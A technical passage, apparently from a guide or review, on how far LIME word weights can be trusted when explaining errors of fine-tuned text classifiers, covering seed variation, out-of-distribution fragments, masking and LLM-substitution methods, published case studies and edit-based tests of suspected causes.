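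Only two of the variants in the survey are specifically for text, and neither addresses stability. Several general variants, including S-LIME and BayLIME, can handle text. DLIME is designed for tables of medical data, where finding a patient with similar values makes more sense than finding a similar sentence that differs only in chosen words.

An explanation can be stable without being faithful. For example, a method that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly stable. BayLIME's weights can become more stable because the prior pulls them towards what the user already believed. OptiLIME chooses a kernel width, but its weights still depend on that width. Stabilised variants for text typically still remove or mask words, so they too rely on the classifier's scores for damaged utterances.

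The evidence for variants of LIME is limited. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the variants they reviewed, and many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME. For a fine-tuned classifier of short utterances, taking more samples is usually a simpler way to reduce random variation. At the speed Rodrigues and Vas measured for RoBERTa, classifying 50,000 texts, ten times LIME's default, takes about two minutes.

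### Variation between retrained classifiers

Random seeds also affect fine-tuning. They determine the order of the training examples, the starting values of the classification head, and which neurons the training procedure temporarily switches off. Two classifiers with the same accuracy may therefore rely on different words.

Loncour and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, or its French counterpart CamemBERT, 200 times for each task, changing only the random seed. They compared explanations from models of equivalent accuracy, using texts that all of these models labelled the same way. They produced the explanations with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network as AttnLRP does. This method involves no random sampling, so any differences between the explanations came from the training.

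In an artificial task, ten-word sentences contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other. The explanations were almost identical across models. The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. For that class, the average correlation between explanations fell to about 0.7. In real tasks, explanations were more stable for separating astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for separating news articles from opinion pieces, where the vocabulary is less distinctive.

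Many conversational categories resemble the class without "James". An utterance may be classified as "neutral" or "statement" largely because it lacks signs of the other categories, but an explanation can only highlight words that are present. Word weights for these predictions therefore probably need more checking than weights for "question".

A speech study found a similar dependence on the task. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the speech model wav2vec2 with nine seeds and measured how much the most important 20% of input parts overlapped between models. When the parts were very brief slices of sound, the overlap for LIME was usually barely higher than for shuffled scores. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, generally agreed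 better on the same models, so much of LIME's disagreement probably came from the method rather than the models. LIME reached acceptable agreement only when it removed whole words and the task was to recognise the intent of a spoken command, which depends on particular words. It did not consistently reach that level for identifying the speaker or the speaker's gender.

A developer who wants to explain why a deployed classifier made an error needs LIME weights for that classifier, even if a retrained one would have classified the text correctly. Variation between retrained models matters when the developer claims that classifiers learn a shortcut from the training data. To support that claim, the developer should find the shortcut in several classifiers trained with different seeds.

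### Why scores on fragments can be arbitrary

Removing "why" and the punctuation from "Great, why five?" leaves "Great five". The training data may contain nothing like this text, in which case it is out-of-distribution. Fine-tuning trains the classifier to score the training utterances correctly, which constrains its scores on similar texts but not on out-of-distribution ones. Its score for such a text may depend heavily on the random starting values of the classification head, the order of the training examples, or settings such as the learning rate.

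*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example. Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation compares the classifier's score for the word with its score for a lone mask token. The mask token never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the classifier cannot have learned its score from that data.

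The three researchers object that people take a word's weight in such an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, while part of the weight comes from accidents of training. They call the explanation "socially misaligned", because it communicates something other than what people expect. They do not claim that it is false, since the trained classifier does give "Great five" a certain score, and removing "why" did change its output.

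The invented scores for "Great, why five?" show how one arbitrary score can change every word weight. With equally weighted masks, each of the eight texts contributes a quarter of its score to each word weight. Suppose retraining with another seed raised the probability of "question" for the text with only "why" removed from 0.05 to 0.45 and changed nothing else. The weight of "five" for "question" would rise from +0.025 to +0.125, and that of "why" would fall from +0.40 to +0.30, even though the classifier would treat the real utterance exactly as before.

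*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) provides direct evidence of the problem. If masks replace every word of a text, only its length remains, but a sensible classifier should still do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common category. RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

The problem arises more often when more words are missing. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, measured the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT models on three tasks. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, while deleting about half the words, as LIME does on average, lowered it by 16 to 26. Some of that loss comes from the evidence removed with the words rather than from the unnatural text.

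LIME's word deletions may cause fewer problems in conversation than in written prose. Short phrases such as "Why five?" and "Great" are ordinary utterances, and the transcripts used to train a classifier contain many incomplete sentences. This doesn't help with longer turns, because deleting half the words of a tutor's explanation rarely leaves something a tutor would say.

### Comparing removal methods

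To separate the effect of missing evidence from that of unnatural text, Hase and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in five different ways. Each method left nearly the same evidence, so differences in accuracy between methods mostly reflected how badly each one disrupted the classifier. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with ten seeds each on two datasets, SST-2 (film-review sentences labeled by sentiment) and SNLI (sentence pairs labeled by whether one follows from the other).

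| Removal method | What the classifier receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | A mask token in each gap | Among the two least disruptive |
| Hidden attention position | The full text, with attention to the removed tokens switched off | Among the two least disruptive |
| Deletion | A shorter text | Up to 4.7 points less accurate than hidden positions (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | A vector of zeros in each gap | Up to 10.5 points less accurate than mask tokens (BERT, SST-2) |
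| Substitute words | Many versions with words proposed by a language model, whose scores are averaged | Often more than 10 points less accurate than the best method |

For a classifier with ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers recommend either replacing removed words with the mask token or hiding their attention positions. The mask token is easier to use with LIME because LIME passes text to the classifier. Hiding attention positions requires a function that turns LIME's list of removed words into an attention mask.

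The poor result for substitutes is surprising because they produce the most natural text. A likely reason is that the inserted words also affect the classifier's prediction. When 80% of a review is missing, a language model can easily complete it as a review of the opposite kind.

These tests measured accuracy, not the quality of word weights, and neither dataset contains conversation. A developer can repeat the comparison with little compute by using each method to remove the same random words from a few hundred held-out utterances and checking which method preserves accuracy best.

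### Training on partly masked utterances

A more thorough remedy is to train the classifier on damaged texts too. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each text to its training batch, keeping the label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on damaged texts improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared, but accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

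Madsen and colleagues avoided even that loss. During training, they masked half of the examples in each batch, choosing a rate between 0% and 100% for each, and left the rest intact. RoBERTa's accuracy on unmasked text did not fall on any of 16 datasets, although some models needed about twice as many passes through the data, and training was sometimes unstable on two artificial tasks. The researchers also ran a statistical test comparing the network's internal vectors for masked test texts with those for validation data. Masked texts consistently passed only after the modified training. Passing does not prove that a text is in-distribution, since the test may have missed a difference.

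On these models, explanations based on masking words were generally more faithful than those based on gradients. The comparison did not include LIME. The closest method was leave-one-out, which masks one word at a time and records the change in the score. LIME would probably benefit too, because it masks more words at once and so depends more on how well the classifier handles damaged text.

Masked training produces a different classifier, which is a drawback for someone investigating errors. The new classifier may no longer make the mistakes that prompted the investigation, or it may make them for other reasons. Training a classifier to predict labels from a few words might also make it rely more on single keywords, although neither study tested this. It is therefore best to decide on masked training before the first classifier goes into use. A developer who adopts it later should count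 the errors again and explain those the new classifier makes.

### LIME-LLM and generated substitutes

Another approach is to have a language model fill the gaps, so that every perturbed text reads naturally. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) choose which words to keep and ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to replace the rest. Half of the replacements should preserve the predicted category, and the other half should push the text towards a different one. The remaining steps are much as in LIME, but each explanation uses 20 texts instead of thousands.

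The researchers tested the method on fine-tuned BERT classifiers with 150 texts, 50 each from SST-2 (sentiment), HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (grammatical acceptability). People had highlighted the words that justified each label. The main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a highlighted word ranks above an unhighlighted one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
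|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LIME with its ranking reversed | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.745 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM's scores are 34%, 87% and 135% higher than LIME's, but the two larger gains are doubtful. LIME scored far below chance on HateXplain and CoLA, and the second row, which is 1 minus the first, shows that reversing LIME's ranking would have beaten LIME-LLM on both. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results to broken texts, which on CoLA "provide no signal". But a method with no signal should score about 0.5, and a score of 0.255 requires a strong signal in the wrong direction.

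One possible cause is that LIME explained the wrong category, since by default it explains the one with index 1. In the usual numbering, that is "acceptable" in CoLA and "normal" in HateXplain, but the test included only unacceptable sentences from CoLA and hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain. In SST-2 it is "positive", which would be wrong for half of the balanced sample and give a score near 0.5. All three results fit this explanation, but it is still a conjecture. Until someone rules it out, the size of the improvement is unknown.

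Agreement with human highlights also measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Several features of LIME-LLM could raise plausibility whatever the classifier does. It tends to mask words that seem important in advance, such as strong sentiment words, and the researchers refined its instructions using examples of highlighted words. With only 20 texts for a sentence of about 20 words, the classifier's scores can barely determine all the weights, so the choice of texts has a large influence. Replacing Claude with GPT-4.1 lowered LIME-LLM's score on SST-2 from 0.681 to 0.578.

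Finally, the researchers deliberately tested only correctly classified texts, to examine valid decisions rather than errors. When a classifier is wrong, a faithful explanation may well highlight words that no person would choose, and a method that favours plausible words could hide the cause. The results therefore do not show that LIME-LLM would help with a confusion pair.

### The objection that substitutes add evidence

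Replacing a word removes one word and adds another. If a language model turns "Great, why five?" into "Sorry, why five?", a change in the score may come from losing "Great" or from gaining "Sorry". The problem is worse when the language model is used to pick words that favour another category, because the weight of "Great" then partly measures how strongly its replacement favours that category.

One reply is to average over many substitutes, so that no single one matters much. Pham and colleagues found a basic flaw in weighting the substitutes by a language model's probabilities. BERT can predict "hot" in "hot air balloons" with near certainty, so the original word dominates the average. The text hardly changes, and "hot" gets a weight near zero even if the classifier depends on it. The weight stayed near zero when the researchers randomized the classifier's final layer. In their three datasets,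 BERT predicted the missing word correctly between 49% and 65% of the time. Set phrases in conversation, such as "why don't you", would be especially prone to this problem.

Mihaila and colleagues respond by controlling the substitution. They keep the other words unchanged, which rules out the side effects of a free paraphrase, and their instructions forbid synonyms for important masked words. They also tested LLiMe, an earlier method that paraphrases freely. LLiMe scored between 0.391 and 0.480 on the three datasets and failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain texts, probably because the language model refused to paraphrase abuse. Controlled substitution seems better than free paraphrase, but it still adds new words.

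Generated texts also don't always have the intended effect. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five ways of making small edits intended to change a BERT classifier's output. Edits by large language models read naturally but often failed to change the prediction. Older methods that used the classifier's internals to choose substitutes changed it more often.

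Another defence is that every removal method compares a word with an alternative, either its absence (deletion) or another word (substitution). The result is meaningful as long as the explanation names the alternative, as in "'Great' raises the score for affirmation compared with 'Okay'". LIME-LLM loses this clarity because it mixes neutral and opposing substitutes in a single weight.

Evidence is mixed on whether filling the gaps left by deleted words improves LIME itself. Pham and colleagues had BERT fill each gap in LIME's perturbed texts with the word it rated most likely. Agreement with human highlights on film reviews fell slightly, from an F1 of 0.568 to 0.557. The weights did slightly but consistently better in tests that remove the highest-ranked words from the data and retrain the classifier. When only one word was missing, replacing it was not reliably better than deleting it.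 This suggests that, for short utterances, removing fewer words may work as well as filling the gaps.

### Checking a set of weights for these effects

A developer does not need to retrain anything to look for signs that unnatural texts are largely responsible for the weights. The check that takes the least computation is to refit the surrogate on stored scores after dropping every text that has lost more than half its words. For "Great, why five?", the strictest version compares the full utterance only with the three texts that lack one word. The contrast changes by +1.00 for "Great", −0.45 for "why" and −0.10 for "five", compared with weights of +0.90, −0.55 and −0.05 from all eight texts. The signs and the order are the same, so the diagnosis does not depend on the shortest fragments.

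The next check is to run LIME both by deleting words and by replacing them with mask tokens. These methods damage the text in different ways, so if a word's weight keeps its sign and approximate size under both, it is less likely to result from one kind of damage. The weight could still be misleading, because both methods can shift the classifier's output in the same direction.

It also helps to classify an empty utterance and one that consists only of mask tokens. If the classifier confidently labels both as "hint", its predictions will tend to shift towards "hint" as LIME removes words from a text. Words that merely keep the text recognisable will then seem to be evidence against "hint". The surrogate's intercept often shows the same tendency.

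When several fine-tuned versions of the classifier exist, the developer can score the same perturbed texts with all of them. If the versions agree on the original utterance but disagree on the perturbed texts, random variation in training is affecting the scores. Averaging LIME's weights across the versions reduces this effect, but the average describes the group rather than the classifier that made the error. For that classifier, the texts missing only one or two words are the most reliable evidence.

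## How published studies have read LIME on misclassified utterances

In published studies, researchers usually apply LIME to only a few misclassified utterances. They look at the words with the largest weights and suggest a cause, often without checking whether those words rank just as high when the classifier is right. Many of these suggestions are plausible, but other results in the same papers sometimes point to a different cause.

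### Five errors in detecting tutoring strategies

PedagoSense, the system of Sultan and colleagues, classifies tutors' replies in two steps. A fine-tuned BERT-base first detects whether a reply contains any teaching strategy, and a BERT-large then classifies the strategy as one of eight. The researchers applied LIME only to the detector, which had an F1 of 98.5% on a test set of 223 replies. They explained five misclassified replies, apparently all the errors it made. "Great" had a large positive weight, while "say" and "got" had negative weights, and the researchers blamed all three words for errors. They suggested that the detector may rely too much on a few prominent keywords and too little on context.

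If LIME's weights are faithful, five explanations are enough to show that "great" moved the detector toward the wrong label at least once, but too few to estimate precisely how often this happens. If a word contributed to two of the five errors, the usual 95% interval for its share of errors on new replies runs from 5% to 85%.

The signs of the weights are also ambiguous. If all the weights refer to the same category, "great" and "say" can both have caused errors only if the errors went in opposite directions. By default, LIME would explain the "strategy" category here. In that case, "great" made the detector find strategies where the annotators found none, while "say" and "got" made it miss real ones. The five errors would then have at least two causes, and there would be even fewer explanations for each.

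Sultan and colleagues give no weights for correctly classified replies and did not edit the misclassified ones to test their suggestion. Tutors often use "great" to affirm a correct answer, which is one of the eight strategies, so the word is legitimate evidence of a strategy and probably helps the detector in many of its correct predictions. To show over-reliance, the researchers would need replies such as "Great, see you on Tuesday", where the word has nothing to do with teaching.

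Another result in the paper is better evidence for the keyword hypothesis. Naive Bayes, a simple method that ignores word order, had an F1 of 98.0% on the same test set. It differed from BERT by half a point, or about one reply. Individual words are therefore enough to separate the two categories almost perfectly in these data. This does not prove that BERT relies on them, but it needed little else to classify the replies accurately.

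### Words removed before training

Before training the detector, the researchers lowercased all text, removed punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the"), and reduced words to their dictionary forms. LIME can only measure the effect of what reaches the classifier. Standard stop-word lists include "what", "why", "how", "not" and "you", which are often the words that make a tutor's reply a question or a suggestion.

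For example, "What does the problem say?" would become "problem say". If the detector failed to recognise this as a strategy, LIME would attribute the error to "problem" and "say". The real cause might be the loss of "what" and the question mark, which could not receive weights. Something like this could explain the negative weight of "say".

Retraining the detector on uncleaned replies would show whether the same errors remain without cleaning. BERT does not need this kind of cleaning, since it was pretrained on ordinary sentences. Giving LIME the original reply and cleaning each perturbed text afterwards would not help, because the stop words would appear in the explanation with weights near zero, which could wrongly suggest that they carry no information about the category.

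### Training texts from other sources

The detector's training data may also have created a shortcut. After removing duplicates, Sultan and colleagues had 303 replies without a strategy and 279 with one. They brought each group to 1,000 by adding 697 texts from DailyDialog to the first and 721 replies written by GPT-4o to the second. About 70% of each group therefore came from an outside source, and that source differed between the groups.

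A classifier can do well on such training data partly by distinguishing everyday conversation from GPT-4o's writing. "Great" may be typical of the tutor replies that GPT-4o writes, while "say" and "got" may be typical of everyday conversation. This difference would fit the signs of all three weights if LIME explained the "strategy" category. DailyDialog also contains many questions and suggestions. The researchers treated all the added texts as free of teaching strategies, although "What do you think?" would probably count as a strategy if a tutor asked it.

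The test set contained none of the outside texts, so learning to recognise their source could not have directly raised the test score, though it could have caused some of the errors. But the researchers also trained models without the outside texts, balancing the categories with only 24 artificial examples interpolated between real ones. BERT then had an F1 of 97.3%, and Naive Bayes had 97.7%. The categories were therefore easy to separate without the outside texts, and adding those texts did not visibly harm BERT's performance on this test set.

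These results do not show whether the detector relies on a shortcut. Comparing its two versions would help, because if "great", "say" and "got" have large weights only in the version trained with outside texts, the added data are probably the reason. A simpler check is to count how often each word occurs in the original replies, the DailyDialog texts and the GPT-4o texts.

### The classifier that made most of the errors

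The BERT-large that chooses among eight strategies did much worse than the detector, scoring 56.65% on accuracy and 45.95% on macro-F1. Apart from questions, it did moderately well only at affirming an answer and explaining a concept, averaging about 67% accuracy on each. It averaged between 25% and 30% on the other five strategies. The published accuracies fit a test set of 173 replies, which would mean about 75 errors, fifteen times as many as the detector made. Yet the paper contains no LIME analysis of this classifier.

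Sultan and colleagues attribute the poor results for hints and examples to subtle or ambiguous distinctions, and recommend more data. For a third task, recommending what a tutor should do next, they read the conversations leading up to each reply and found overlap between those for hints and those for strategies. But the eight-category classifier receives only the reply. A hint and a strategy can suit the same moment in a lesson and still differ clearly in wording, so this finding does not show whether the replies themselves overlap.

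Blind re-annotation of the replies would answer that question, but LIME cannot. For the errors that remained, 75 cases would be enough to start comparing contrast weights between hints and strategies. Five errors from a nearly perfect detector allow much less analysis.

### Arabic tweets with several speech acts

A misclassified utterance may contain more than one act. Alshehri, Alhothali and Alowidi (2024), in *Arabic Tweet Act*, had native speakers label 22,352 tweets, mostly in Arabic dialects, as assertion, expression, request, question, recommendation or other. They fine-tuned several Arabic versions of BERT on these tweets and on an older dataset, ArSAS. For each dataset, they used LIME to explain the best single model's predictions for four tweets, two classified correctly and two incorrectly, and showed the seven largest weights for each tweet.

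One of the misclassified tweets contains a question followed by a recommendation. Its gold label was "recommendation", but the classifier predicted "expression". The researchers concluded that it is hard to predict a single act for a text that contains several. No individual word causes the error in such a case, and classifying smaller units or allowing several labels may fix it.

This explains why the tweet was difficult, but not why the classifier chose "expression", which was neither of the two acts. The confusion matrix suggests that the imbalance between categories also contributed. Expressions make up 49% of the test tweets, and the classifier labelled 57 of the 76 misclassified recommendations as expressions. Alshehri and colleagues blame this imbalance for the classifier's general tendency to predict "expression".

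The classifier made 703 errors on this test set, and the researchers explained two of them. They did not test their interpretation by changing the tweets. They could have split the tweet where the recommendation begins and classified the parts separately. If the classifier labelled the parts "question" and "recommendation", it can recognise each act on its own, and the error comes from combining them.

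The study handled punctuation better than PedagoSense did. Before training, the researchers replaced question marks and exclamation marks with words, so LIME could give them weights. But they deleted emojis, so the explanations omit any influence emojis had on how people labelled the tweets.

### An aircraft question mistaken for an airport question

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification*, went further and retrained their classifiers. They used ATIS, a set of flight enquiries, and SNIPS, a set of voice assistant requests with seven intents. A program marked the words that should indicate the intent, mostly the main verb and its object. To check the marking, they showed three language experts only the marked words from 200 utterances per dataset. The experts chose the right intent about 96% of the time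 on ATIS and 98% on SNIPS.

The researchers used LIME and integrated gradients to examine an enquiry about the types of aircraft at Charlotte airport. BERT relied on the word "airport" and chose the airport intent instead of the aircraft intent. The researchers attributed the error to the airport intent having more training examples. They retrained BERT with an added penalty that pushed it to rely on the marked words, and it classified the enquiry correctly.

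This is stronger evidence than a highlighted word alone, because the researchers acted on the suspected cause and the error disappeared. But retraining changes the whole network, so ordinary retraining from another random seed might also have corrected the error, and they do not report that comparison. The case may also be isolated, since BERT missed only one of the nine test utterances with the aircraft intent (a recall of 0.89). Counting how often "airport" occurs in the training utterances of each intent would test the proposed cause more directly.

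The researchers also scored explanations across the test sets by comparing the five highest-ranked words with the marked ones. For BERT on ATIS, LIME's explanations had an F1 of only 0.26, although the classifier was 97.2% accurate. If four of the 14 words in the Charlotte enquiry were marked, choosing five at random would give an average F1 of about 0.32, so 0.26 is no better than chance at that length. The researchers conclude that models can classify well but explain poorly. The score could be low because BERT relied on words other than the marked ones, but it could also be low because LIME explained the wrong category.

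### The same pattern as a fault and as a strength

Sultan and colleagues saw large LIME weights on a few keywords as a possible weakness. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) instead treats them as confirmation that the classifier works, because LIME highlighted derogatory terms rather than neutral words.

In one of the paper's own examples, the classifier gave a tweet a 63% probability of being hateful, and the two most influential words were a sexist slur and "yall". "Yall" is an informal way to address a group and is common in some dialects of English, so its large weight may mean that the classifier associates a dialect with hate. One tweet cannot establish that, but "yall" is a better lead for an error analysis than the slur.

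Highlights that match human expectations are weak evidence that a classifier is good. In *A Benchmark Dataset And LLMs Comparison For NFR Classification With Explainable AI*, Sakib, Akib and colleagues (2025) marked keywords in 80 sentences from software requirements and counted a hit when LIME's highlights agreed with those keywords. RoBERTa had 72 hits (90%) and CodeBERT, a model pretrained on program code, had 77, but RoBERTa's F1 was only 0.30, compared with 0.78 for CodeBERT.

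*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) measures reliance on keywords directly by testing a classifier on texts that lack them. The classifier is DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned to recognise seven emotion categories. Its accuracy was 82.5% on texts rich in emotion keywords but 5.2% on texts that conveyed emotion only through the situation, below the 14.3% expected from guessing. It still gave the second group a higher average probability of being emotional than matched neutral texts (0.44 against 0.24). It could often detect that some emotion was present but rarely identified which one.

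Part of the drop may come from differences between clinical descriptions and the Reddit comments used for training. Even so, a 77-point drop across a whole set of texts is much stronger evidence of keyword reliance than a few highlighted words. LIME would also rank the words in the keyword-free texts, but the ranking would not show that the missing keywords were the problem.

### Adding up weights across explanations

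Combining many explanations can reveal patterns that a handful cannot. Alsaid (2026), in *Assessing the Performance of AI Models in Misinformation Detection*, applied LIME to 2,000 tweets for each of several models. The models sorted tweets about the war in Ukraine by communicative motive, such as signalling affiliation or managing one's image. For the correctly classified tweets, Alsaid computed how much of the total weight belonged to 102 keywords associated with the categories:

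$$\text{keyword share}=\frac{\sum_{j\in K}|\beta_j|}{\sum_j|\beta_j|}$$

Here $K$ is the set of keywords in a tweet, and the sums cover the tweet's 20 most influential words. The average share for RoBERTa was 16.9%, and Alsaid concluded that the models rely mainly on context.

Alsaid then deleted all the keywords from the data and retrained the models. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 88.7%. The published figures for each category allow a comparison between LIME's weights and the actual loss:

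| Category | Keyword share of LIME weight (RoBERTa) | Fall in F1 without keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and beliefs | 60.4% | 12.9 points |
| Cultural agency | 21.6% | 9.5 points |
| Image curation | 16.4% | 10.4 points |
| Conflict engagement | 1.7% | 6.4 points |
| Relationship management | 1.6% | 7.2 points |
| Affiliation and politics | 0.0% | 6.0 points |

The three categories with the largest keyword shares also had the largest drops in F1, so the combined weights contained useful information about this classifier. But F1 fell by six points even in the category whose keyword share was zero. Part of the general loss may come from the retraining, which used three passes through the data instead of five.

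A BiLSTM, an older kind of network, had a similar keyword share of 15.8%, but its accuracy fell from 96.9% to 16.7% after retraining. LIME seems to have missed an almost total dependence on keywords, but the retraining may have failed instead. The new accuracy is one in six, and the macro-F1 of 0.048 is exactly what a classifier would get by giving every tweet the same label. If the retraining did fail, the drop is weak evidence of what the original network relied on.

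Another weakness of the keyword share is that it adds up absolute values, so random variation in the weights of unimportant words never cancels out. Suppose one keyword determines a prediction and has a weight of 0.30, while 19 irrelevant words each have a weight of 0.02 or −0.02. The absolute values of the irrelevant weights add up to 0.38, so the keyword's share is only $0.30/0.68$, or 44%. A low share is therefore poor evidence that a classifier uses context.

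### Counting words in errors and correct predictions

Alsaid's averages cover only correct predictions, so they don't show what is different about the errors. For a confusion pair, counting how often each word ranks high among the errors and among the correct predictions is more useful. Suppose a developer explains 50 strategies misclassified as hints and 50 classified correctly. The developer uses the same score for all 100, the logit of "hint" minus the logit of "strategy", because the predicted category's score minus the gold category's score would always be zero for a correct prediction. A word ranks high if its weight is among the three largest positive weights in an explanation.

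| Word | Ranks high in errors | Ranks high in correct predictions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | Does not distinguish the errors |
| try | 20 of 50 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | Possible cause |
| maybe | 3 of 50 (6%) | 1 of 50 (2%) | Too few cases |

The word "great" favours "hint" just as often when the classifier correctly chooses "strategy", so it doesn't explain why these 50 utterances went wrong. Someone who explained only the errors would blame it because it is the most frequent word on the list. It could still have been decisive in a particular error, and an edit test could check this.

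"Try" is a better candidate. The difference between 40% and 10% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{50}+\frac{0.1\times0.9}{50}}\approx 0.08$$

so a gap of 30 points is unlikely to be chance if "try" was the only word under suspicion. If the developer compared hundreds of words, some large gaps would appear by chance. A simple safeguard is to find candidate words in one half of the explanations and check them in the other half.

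A word can rank high only in utterances that contain it, so each count combines two quantities:

$$P(\text{ranks high})=P(\text{occurs})\times P(\text{ranks high}\mid\text{occurs})$$

Suppose "try" ranks high in 20 errors and 5 correct predictions. If it occurs in 25 errors and 6 correct predictions, it ranks high in about 80% of the utterances that contain it in both groups. The classifier then treats the word much the same in both, and the errors contain it more often. If "try" instead occurs in 25 utterances of each group, it ranks high in 80% of them among the errors but only 20% among the correct predictions. Its effect must then depend on other words, so the next step is to look for phrases or combinations.

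The correctly classified hints are a useful third group for comparison. If "try" often ranks high there too, the classifier normally uses it as a sign of a hint, and the misclassified strategies also contain it. If it ranks high only in the errors, the classifier's predictions may depend on something unusual about those utterances.

Counting only the top words can miss errors in which many small weights add up. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya discuss the question "What are my meal options on airlines from Boston to Denver", which models tend to assign to the airline intent instead of the meal intent. Suppose the contrast weights, with positive values favouring "airline", are −0.30 for "meal", +0.15 for "airlines" and +0.06 for each of "from", "Boston", "to" and "Denver". "Meal" has the largest weight and supports the right answer, but the other five weights add up to +0.39. Recording how often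 the largest weight in an error favours the gold category helps to identify such cases.

Related words also need grouping, since "great", "good" and "excellent" may each be too rare to show a pattern but common enough to show one when counted together as praise. One model for this is the set of rules Ben Khalifa and colleagues used to tag negations and interjections. The developer should define the groups before comparing the counts, because someone who has seen the counts can easily find a grouping that makes a difference look large.

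### Display errors in right-to-left languages

A correct explanation in Arabic, Hebrew, Persian or Urdu can be unreadable when drawn as a chart. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, found that the standard bar charts for LIME and SHAP reverse the letters of each word in these languages. In Arabic, Persian and Urdu, the charts also separate letters that should join. The fault lies in Matplotlib, the library that draws the charts, and does not affect the word weights.

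The researchers drew 200 words per language as chart labels and used text-recognition software to read them back. The character error rate, roughly the share of characters the software misread, ranged from 0.82 for Arabic to 0.98 for Urdu. A common workaround is to convert the letters to their joined forms and reverse their order before drawing. This lowered the rate to about 0.01 for Arabic and Persian. It also worked for Hebrew but failed for Urdu, where the rate rose to almost 1.

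Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, corrects the default display for Arabic and Persian. But code that still contains the workaround now reverses the text in all four languages without an error message. Urdu also needs a suitable font to appear in its usual script style. Zia and Malik offer a package that draws the labels correctly under both the old and new versions.

Anyone analysing errors in these languages should therefore note the Matplotlib version and compare a few chart labels with the original utterances. LIME can also save an explanation as a web page, where the browser draws the text instead of Matplotlib. Counts across many explanations are safest when taken directly from the stored words and weights, which the display fault does not affect.

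## Testing whether the highlighted words caused the errors

LIME's word weights suggest which word caused an error, but they are averages over many copies of the utterance with words removed. To find out whether the word mattered in the original utterance, and whether it causes other errors, the developer has to change the utterances or the training data and see how the classifier responds. The developer can do this in four ways, each of which gives stronger evidence than the one before but takes more work. These are deleting the word from the misclassified utterance, inserting it into correctly classified ones, writing pairs of utterances that differ only in the suspected cue, and changing the training data and retraining.

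### Deleting or replacing the word

In the worked example, removing "Great" from "Great, why five?" corrects the label, giving "question" a probability of 0.80. MSDN Magazine (2018) published an early test of this kind, using LUIS, a Microsoft service for recognising intents. For "what are annual rates for my savings accounts", the top intent was "personal accounts", with a probability of 0.56. LIME, run with 500 texts, gave "my" a weight of 0.30, so removing "my" should have lowered the probability to 0.26. It did, and "other services" became the top intent. "Annual" had a weight of −0.27, so removing it should have raised the probability to 0.83, but it rose only to 0.71. Deleting "my" had about twice the effect of deleting "annual", although their weights were almost the same size.

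LIME's perturbed texts usually include the utterance with only the highlighted word deleted, so a deletion test checks the surrogate's estimate but adds little new evidence. Replacing the word adds more, because LIME has not used the resulting text. If the classifier labels both "Okay, why five?" and "Right, why five?" as questions, its error on "Great, why five?" depends on "Great" rather than on any short opening word.

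A corrected label can also mean that the classifier was nearly undecided, in which case deleting almost any word might have reversed its choice. The developer can check this by deleting a control word, such as the one whose weight is closest to zero. Suppose "try" has the largest contrast weight in 40 errors. If deleting "try" corrects 24 of them and deleting the control word corrects 4, "try" mattered in many of these errors. If deleting the control word corrects 20, most of the 24 corrections are little evidence that "try" caused the errors.

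A word may also have caused the error even if deleting it leaves the label unchanged. In "Great, perfect, why five?", each word of praise may be enough on its own to produce the label "affirmation", so deleting only one changes nothing. Deleting both would show whether they caused the label. Some deletions also change the meaning of the sentence. Without "not", "I'm not angry" expresses anger, so a new label would be correct.

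Even a clear result applies only to the utterance tested. It shows that the classifier would not have made this error without the word, but the same word may help it classify other utterances correctly, as "great" does in most affirmations.

### Inserting the word into correct utterances

An insertion test shows whether the word has the same effect in other utterances. The developer takes correctly classified questions that do not contain "great", adds it at the start, and counts how many become affirmations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used the same measure for cues they had planted in images:

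$$\text{insertion rate}=P(\text{output becomes } c \text{ after insertion}\mid \text{cue absent, output not } c)$$

Here $c$ is the category that the cue is supposed to favour. They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if the rate was above 0.85, and as normal if the rate was below 0.1 for every cue and category. The rates for the words behind a confusion pair will often fall between these limits, because a classifier of conversation has other evidence to use.

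This test also needs control words. Suppose adding "great" to the start of 100 questions changes the classifier's label from question to affirmation for 35 of them, and adding "okay" does so for 5. Then about 30 of the 35 changes depend on the choice of word, and the other 5 may come from adding any opening word.

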